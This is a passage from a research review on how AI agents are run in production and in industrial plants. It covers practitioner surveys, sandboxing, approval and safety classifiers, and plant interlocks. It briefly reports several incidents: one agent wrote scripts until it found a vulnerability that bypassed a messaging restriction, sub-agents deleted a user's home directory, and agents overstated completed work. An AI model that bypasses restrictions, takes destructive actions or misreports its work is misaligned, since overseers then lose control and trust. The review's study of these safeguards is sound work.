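Of the 20 interviewed teams, 17 wrote their own code to call the model. Two of these had started with a framework such as CrewAI and dropped it before production. Teams gave three main reasons for building in-house:

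- Flexibility: they had to connect the agent to their own data and infrastructure. One company, which installs agents for many different clients, needed its own code to coordinate them.
- Simplicity: the basic agent loop is easy to write, while a large framework adds dependencies and layers of code.
- Security: some companies prohibit certain outside libraries.

None of these reasons is that agents built on a framework failed more often. Fewer dependencies should help reliability, since changes in outside software caused 22% of the faults that Shah and colleagues classified. But a company's own loop can also have bugs, and it has no outside users to find them.

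By contrast, 61% of surveyed teams used a framework, most often LangChain or LangGraph. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams belonged to late-stage or mature companies, which can probably spare engineers to write and maintain their own code. The survey reached people partly through an online course and public events about agents, where framework users may be more common.

Framework use also seems to be growing. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* identifies frameworks from the software dependencies of its customers' services rather than from people's recollections. The share of organisations using one rose from about 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% a year later. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, warns that frameworks can add hidden steps and retries, and suggests replacing inefficient parts with custom code. Some companies may therefore start with a framework and gradually replace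 it.

### How unreliable agents reach production

The interviewed teams used agents despite their remaining reliability problems, mostly by limiting the damage a mistake could cause.

Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates outages, writes a bug report and proposes a repair, which an engineer has to carry out. A wrong diagnosis wastes the engineer's time but doesn't break the service. A read-only refund agent could look up the order and the policy, then draft a payment for a clerk.

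Three teams used a sandbox. One agent updates code in a copy of the live system, and the changes go live only after they pass automated checks. This works well when software can check the result.

One team put a wrapper interface between the agent and its production tools. The agent can call only the functions the wrapper offers, and cannot see the details of the system behind them. For example, a refund wrapper could accept an order number and calculate the amount itself, so the model could not request $800 for an $80 kettle.

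Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but the agent could bypass the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

An agent's presence in production is weak evidence that it is reliable, because an agent that is wrong a fifth of the time could still help an engineer who checks every suggestion. Of the surveyed systems, 52% serve the company's own employees, who can often spot a mistake before it does harm. If the company fully automates the workflow, it removes the check that made the agent's error rate acceptable.

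Some teams reduce checking by having a second model score each answer. Experts review the answers with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The random sample is important because models often fail to distinguish their good answers from their bad ones. It also lets the company estimate how many errors get through.

### Later interviews and surveys

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people who build agents for software engineering, held between February and May 2026, and a survey of another 80. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees had no trustworthy way to judge whether an agent's output was good, even though software should be among the easiest work to check, because developers can run the code and test it. Existing tests sometimes reject a better solution. The same agent can also get different scores on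 two runs, so a developer may not know whether a change made it worse or the second run was unlucky.

An agent's behaviour can also change when the provider updates the model, even if the team has changed nothing. Pan and colleagues found that some teams keep an old model running because a newer one would break their workflow. In March 2026 GPT-4o, released in 2024, was still the most common model in Datadog's records of customer requests. Many deployed agents may therefore run on models much less capable than those at the top of current benchmarks.

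Several interviewees also admitted that their teams put performance before safety. In one incident, a production agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability that let it bypass a restriction on broadcasting messages. In another, thousands of sub-agents ran out of room for their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. OpenClaw apparently lost Yue's instruction in a similar way before clearing the inbox. These are anecdotes, but they help explain why 81% of survey respondents considered it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt, for example by restricting permissions or intercepting tool calls.

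Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, asked 16 practitioners at 12 companies how far they had automated software development. Seven companies had only assistants in production, for tasks such as writing and explaining code. Four used agents for bounded tasks such as code review, and one ran several coordinated agents. None used agents to build complete software from a general goal. Four companies had tested more automation than they had put into production. The practitioners trusted human review more than any other check, but it was a bottleneck because agents can produce code faster than people can read it.

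LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* is much larger, with 1,340 responses from late 2025. It found that 57% of respondents had agents in production, and about a third named quality as the main barrier. LangChain's definition of quality includes accuracy, consistency, tone and compliance with company policy, so that figure doesn't measure reliability alone. While 89% had some way to observe what their agents did, only 52% tested them on a fixed set of examples. Even among those with agents in production, 23% did no evaluation.

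LangChain sells tools for observing and evaluating agents, so it benefits if companies see a gap in their testing. Its survey probably attracted people who already use its products. Of the respondents, 63% worked in technology and only 3% in manufacturing, so the results may not apply to factories.

Unlike the surveys, Datadog's records include a failure rate. About 5% of model calls returned an error in February 2026 and 2% in March. Almost a third of the March errors came from customers exceeding the provider's limit on requests. If errors were independent, a refund with four model calls would have about an 8% chance of at least one error at the March rate. In practice, errors from request limits come in bursts, so they would affect fewer refunds but could stop many at once. Repeating a failed model call is fairly safe because the call moves no money, though too many retries can prolong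 the overload.

### The missing failures

These studies can describe common practice among successful teams, but they can't show which practices made them successful. Pan and colleagues interviewed only teams with an agent in production or pilot, and 16 of the 20 (80%) used structured workflows. If 80% of abandoned projects also used them, the finding would be no evidence that structure helps, but nobody interviewed a comparable group of failed projects to find out.

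The samples are also fairly narrow. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and events, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. Lyu and colleagues drew 15 of their 20 interviewees from large technology companies, and all of them described agents they had helped to build. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they had sampled very different companies. Pan and colleagues advise treating their results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

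### Whether the limits have loosened

The production study describes agents built on models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Prototypes and research systems already ran for more steps than deployed agents. Teams may tighten step limits before deployment, or the prototypes may be an early sign that limits on deployed agents will loosen.

The best later evidence comes from coding agents and measures time instead of steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the length of Claude Code's turns, which is how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better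 models were only part of the cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it larger tasks.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several Claude Code plans to "auto mode", in which a classifier model, instead of the user, checks whether each action is safe or dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Much of this increase follows directly from the change, since the old default repeatedly stopped to ask for approval. The increase shows how much freedom users now give the agent, but it does not show that the agent has become nine times more dependable.

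The limits on coding agents have clearly loosened, but there is much less evidence about agents that handle refunds and other business processes. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 73% appeared to have some human involvement and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls from limited context, and nearly half of them were for software engineering.

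### How well human approval works

Approving each action by hand is the most direct form of control, but many users give it up. New Claude Code users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests.

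Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

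Human review would have added very little to the classifier. People rejected six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting a real system. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, and its article doesn't report how often the classifier blocks safe commands. Still, the decline over a session is a serious warning for any business that relies on repeated approvals. If 100 of the day's 10,000 refunds were wrong, a refund clerk who did as badly as the testers did after 50 requests would catch about five of them.

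In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests do not make people safe. But Willison points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. Willison would rather prevent agents from reaching data and tools that could cause harm.

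People seem to examine larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some users probably rejected plans because they preferred another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people detect danger. But plans appear less often than permission requests and give users more to judge. A shop might similarly get more from a clerk who reviews a few unusual refunds in detail than from one who approves every $80 payment.

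Users can also supervise an agent by interrupting it. Those with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to actively monitoring the work, which is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks, with more opportunities to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruption works only if someone is watching, so it offers little protection to a refund workflow that runs overnight.

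Even enthusiastic users of auto mode keep some manual checks. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he verifies each action on production infrastructure by hand. Users at two other companies require approval before Claude sends messages or code reviews to other people. Vorwerck's article is a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, but these checks match Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

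### A temporary patch or a lasting principle

Short runs and fixed workflows may be a way to compensate for weak models, in which case they will disappear as models improve. Some developers told Lyu and colleagues that rules and fallbacks written for an older model had become "shackles" when a stronger one arrived. Anthropic likewise argues that its models can handle more autonomy than users give them. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

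Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may instead remain as a deliberate design principle. One argument for this is that people know things the agent cannot find out. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes an industrial recommendation system in which an operator judges the changes an agent proposes. Some of the agent's diagnoses were coherent but broke business rules it could not see. Operators also made decisions for reasons that nobody had recorded, such as an upcoming marketing campaign. Even a more capable model could not infer a campaign from data that never mentions it. The company could record more of what its staff know, but it would have to keep those records up to date. The evidence is thin, since the reported statistics come from an eight-day pilot with 16 runs.

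Some limits may also be worth keeping even when errors are rare. A cap on refunds protects the shop from a single very large mistake, whichever model it uses. For the same reason, companies often limit what trusted employees may pay out without a second signature.

Both interpretations are probably right about different limits. Capping the number of steps or fixing their order mostly compensates for the model's mistakes. A company should test whether it still needs such limits whenever it adopts a new model, and repeat each test several times, because consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. Restricted permissions and spending caps limit the damage from any mistake, so a better model is a weaker reason to remove them. Requiring a person to approve every action is harder to defend as a permanent safeguard, because people seem to get worse at it the more often they do it.

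## Trials and safety rules in factories and plants

A chemical release cannot be reversed, so plants have several layers of control. In a distillation column, for example, vapour from the top condenses and collects in a vessel called the reflux drum. Pumps return some of this liquid to the column and send the rest on as product. An ordinary controller keeps the liquid in the drum at a target level, and an operator watches the alarms and can change the target or start a spare pump. If the drum nearly empties anyway, an interlock stops the feed and the heating. An interlock is a fixed rule, usually on separate hardware with its own sensor, that forces equipment into a safe state.

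### Where an agent could sit

An agent could do at least four jobs in such a plant.

| Agent's job | What an error could do | What still stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Advise an operator | Send the operator after the wrong fault while the real one gets worse | The operator's judgement, then the interlocks |
| Plan maintenance | Leave a worn pump in service or take out a healthy one | Spare pumps and the interlocks, if the plan keeps up the interlocks' own tests |
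| Write controller code | Install a fault that appears only in rare conditions | Testing before installation, then the interlocks, if they run separate code |
| Issue commands | Empty the drum or overheat a reactor within minutes | The interlocks and mechanical devices such as relief valves |

An interlock stops the plant when the drum level falls too low, whatever the cause. But it may not activate for years, so engineers have to test it regularly for hidden faults. An agent that postponed those tests could weaken the last protection without sending any commands to the plant.

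Language models are still mostly outside the control layers of operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes them as typically found in a company's business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Closer to the machines, companies typically use narrower machine-learning models, for example to predict when a part will fail.

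### Maintenance planning

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 141 maintenance tasks based on records from four chillers and two air-handling units at a data centre. The team, mostly from IBM, used 2.3 million sensor readings and 11 years of work orders. The agents answered questions in a simulated environment and did not operate any equipment. The team built the agents from several open-source toolkits, so the results do not describe any single framework.

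In one task, the agent was asked to forecast a chiller's energy use. The chiller had been switched off and its power readings were all zero, so the right answer was that there was not enough data to make a forecast.

The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks when a coordinating agent called specialist agents one at a time and read each result before choosing the next step. It completed only 38% when the system had to plan all the steps in advance. Letting the specialists ask the coordinator for clarification raised Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate from 59% to 66%. The code around the model therefore made a large difference here too. Llama 4 Maverick also judged the runs, including its own, but the team chose it as the judge because it agreed with human experts more closely than GPT-4.1 did.

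A search for new kinds of failure in 881 runs found 122 cases in which the agent overstated what it had completed. In maintenance, a technician might never get a work order that the agent reported as issued.

Results also varied by equipment. Agents completed about 27% of the additional tasks about a train's air compressor but nearly all of those from an asset-health system already in production.

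Better access to data improves agents' performance. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) put the data for 139 of the tasks into a graph database, which stores equipment, sensors, events and the links between them. The model only had to write a query, and the database did the counting and searching. GPT-4's score rose from 65% to 82–83%. The researchers' company makes the database, but the result is plausible because many of the original failures were miscounted events or invented equipment names.

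Newer models also do better. *PHMForge* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, solved 80.8% of 99 maintenance tasks on the first attempt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 64.6%. It compares these results with a threshold of about 85% that industrial studies typically cite for unsupervised work. Even that threshold is lenient, since an agent that just met it would fail about one task in seven.

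### Controller code

A programmable logic controller (PLC) reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs in a cycle called a scan, which often repeats many times a second. If an agent writes the program, the model's variability matters less because the finished program is fixed. Engineers can test it before installing it, and the plant runs without the model.

A program can compile and still open the wrong valve, so *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) evaluates programs written by language models scan by scan.

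Formal verification goes further. An engineer writes down a property, such as "the heater is never on when the tank is empty", and a tool called a model checker searches the program's possible states for a sequence of inputs that would violate it. The agent can use any such sequence to repair the code. According to *SemaPLC* (2026), an earlier system called Agents4PLC runs code generation and this kind of checking in a loop, and supplies a benchmark of 117 tasks. SemaPLC adds a rule that makes completion depend on the verification result for the program the agent delivers. Without such a rule, an agent could pass the check, make one more edit and deliver an unverified program.

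Verification proves only the properties that someone has written down, and only for a model of the program. If nobody specified what should happen when a level sensor sticks at "half full", the program can pass every check and still run the tank dry. Verification also cannot show that an electrician wired the sensor to the right input. Agents are therefore better suited to ordinary control code than to interlocks, where no further layer protects against a missing property.

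### Agents that issue commands

The most detailed recent trial of agents issuing commands, *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), used a simulated plant in which a reactor and distillation column turn isopropanol into acetone. The plant had eight ordinary controllers, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks. The trial covered 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a loss of cooling. When nobody intervened, the plant stopped in 18 of them.

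The workflow ran on LangGraph. Software detected an abnormal state, ranked the likely faults and retrieved facts about the equipment involved. The model then proposed up to three commands from a short list. It could change a controller's target within a set range, change the feed rate, start a spare pump, operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It could not alter or bypass an interlock.

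The researchers compared five ways of checking a proposal. The first checked only that the command was valid. The second asked the same model to judge the proposal in a second call. The third used software to simulate the next 30 minutes on a copy of the plant. The fourth used code to check that the proposal cited real measurements, addressed a known hazard and followed the plant's procedures. The fifth combined these rules with a simulation. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

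| Model | No check | Model as judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, able to act every 5 minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, acting only on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, acting only on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, acting only on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, acting only on new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

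Every combination did better than leaving the plant alone. But each one ran each scenario only once, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. Checking had the clearest effect on the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. When a single pump failed, the model did nothing without the rules, but with them it started the spare within 2.5 minutes. The form that the rules required may have guided the model to the right command, so the improvement may not have come from rejecting bad proposals.

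The drum leak shows how a plausible command can do harm. Without the simulation check, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level while liquid was leaking out. The controller then drew off even more liquid, and the interlock stopped the plant after about 23 simulated minutes, compared with 46 when nobody intervened. With the check, the system reduced the feed and the flow back to the column, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended. The agent's mistake reduced production, but the interlock worked with or without it.

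In another scenario, a hydrogen vent lost most of its capacity. GPT-5 nano repeatedly cut the feed rate and changed the pressure target, which upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The vent recovered, but the plant then stopped. An agent allowed to act often can therefore turn a temporary fault into a lasting one.

In the four scenarios with a loss of cooling, no single permitted command the researchers evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. The right response in those cases may be to call a person or shut the plant down in an orderly way, so an agent should not be judged only by how long it keeps production going.

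The trial was easier than a real plant in several ways. The simulation check used an exact copy of the plant, which no operator has. The interlocks read the true state of the process, so their sensors never failed. The researchers paused the plant while the agent was deciding. Mistral 7B with the simulation check took an average of 405 seconds (6.75 minutes) per decision. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, the interlock stopped the plant after 6.9 minutes, so without the pause an average decision would have arrived at about the same time. GPT-5 nano without a check took 8 seconds.

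Stronger models may choose better commands, but they can also be slow. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026), a maintenance benchmark that included GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, the strongest agent averaged 32 minutes per run. That is fast for preparing a maintenance plan but too slow for responding to a failed pump.

### Official guidance and standards

CISA published its guidance on 3 December 2025 with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent information and may not be reliable enough.

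The guidance does not rule out agents that issue commands. It advises plants to limit active control by AI without a person involved, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It also recommends that plants:

- ask first whether an established technology would do the job;
- send data out of the plant network to the AI system, instead of giving the system lasting access to the network;
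- test on separate equipment before moving to production;
- set thresholds at which control returns to ordinary automation or to people;
- keep operators practised in running the plant without AI.

All of this is voluntary. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that at the end of April 2026 the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued further guidance on agents in critical infrastructure and defence. The guidance recommends introducing agents in stages, with close monitoring and human oversight.

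Formal standards are less advanced. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report from the two main international standards bodies. It covers AI used within a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. A technical report describes methods but sets no requirements, so a company cannot certify an agent against it. ISO/IEC is preparing a series of technical specifications with the same title, TS 22440, to succeed it. Part 3, which will contain examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

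CISA notes that existing international standards for AI are aimed mostly at office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that plants require.

### Why an agent is hard to certify

An interlock compares one measurement with one limit, so engineers can test it just below, at and just above that limit. An agent reads alarms, trends and text in practically endless combinations, so passing a test on one combination is weak evidence that it will handle another correctly. Even with deliberate randomness turned off, a small change in the input can lead to a different command. If the provider updates the model, earlier test results may no longer apply.

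Testing alone would also take too long. The lowest safety integrity level for continuous operation allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 300,000 hours of testing without a dangerous failure, or 34 years on a single plant.

Engineers usually leave the agent uncertified and put a simple, verified safety function outside it. For the reflux drum, this is the interlock that stops the feed and heating when the level gets too low. It needs its own sensor and logic, and the agent must have no way to change the interlock's limit. Engineers can then show that the interlock is reliable enough without predicting what the agent will do.

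But the agent still affects the overall risk. The expected accident rate is roughly how often the interlock is needed multiplied by the chance that it fails when needed. If an interlock fails once in 1,000 demands and is needed once in ten years, the expected rate is one accident in 10,000 years. If an agent's mistakes raise the demand to once a year, the rate rises to one in 1,000 years, even though the interlock is unchanged. An agent that prevents trips lowers the risk in the same way, and in the simulated plant the agents prevented far more trips than they caused.

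A separate safety function also protects only against the hazards that engineers anticipated. A drum interlock does not prevent an agent from ruining a batch or wearing out a pump by switching it on and off. Equipment may not respond properly even when the signal is correct. In the simulated plant, an interlock could order the hydrogen vent to open fully, but the faulty vent would open only a fifth as far as normal.

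### The case for and against letting agents act

The best argument for closed-loop use, in which an agent's commands take effect without approval, is speed. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Detection to Action* that many alarms in quick succession can overwhelm operators. An operator with seven minutes to find the fault may not have time to review an agent's proposal as well. Anthropic's test of coding approvals also suggests that people who approve one request after another miss most of the dangerous ones. Requiring approval might therefore add delay without adding much safety.

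The main argument against using agents in plants is that simpler automation may provide much of the same benefit. In seven of the 20 scenarios in the trial by Vyas and Mercangöz, most of the agents failed. Of the other 13, eight involved a failed pump with a healthy spare. A fixed rule that starts the spare when the main pump stops would probably handle many of these within seconds, and engineers could verify it. Agents are more useful when several faults interact in a way that no rule covers, but their commands are also hardest to check in those cases.

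One compromise is to let the agent use only a few easily reversed commands, and only for a limited time. In the design by Vyas and colleagues, code checks each plan against the interlocks and operating limits before the plan takes effect. If the agent finds no acceptable plan in time, a conventional safety system takes over. They tested the design in simulations of a mixing unit and a reactor.

The main trial compared agents with a plant in which nobody responded, not with trained operators or fixed rules for starting spares. Every run also contained a fault, so the results do not measure how often an agent would disturb a healthy plant. This matters because a plant spends most of its time running normally. An agent that made one unnecessary and harmful change a month could cause more stops than it prevented.

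Evidence from physical equipment is even more limited. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents in a control loop for a modular production system. The evaluation tested whether the loop worked and whether extra training made the commands more accurate, but not whether the loop was reliable over months of operation.

A plant could collect much of the missing evidence at little risk by connecting an agent to live data but not to the controls. The agent would record the actions it would have taken, and engineers would compare them with what the operators did. The trial would include long periods of normal operation and real sensor faults and delays. It would not test how the plant responds to the agent's commands, so engineers would still have to try those in a simulator or on test equipment before giving the agent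 control.
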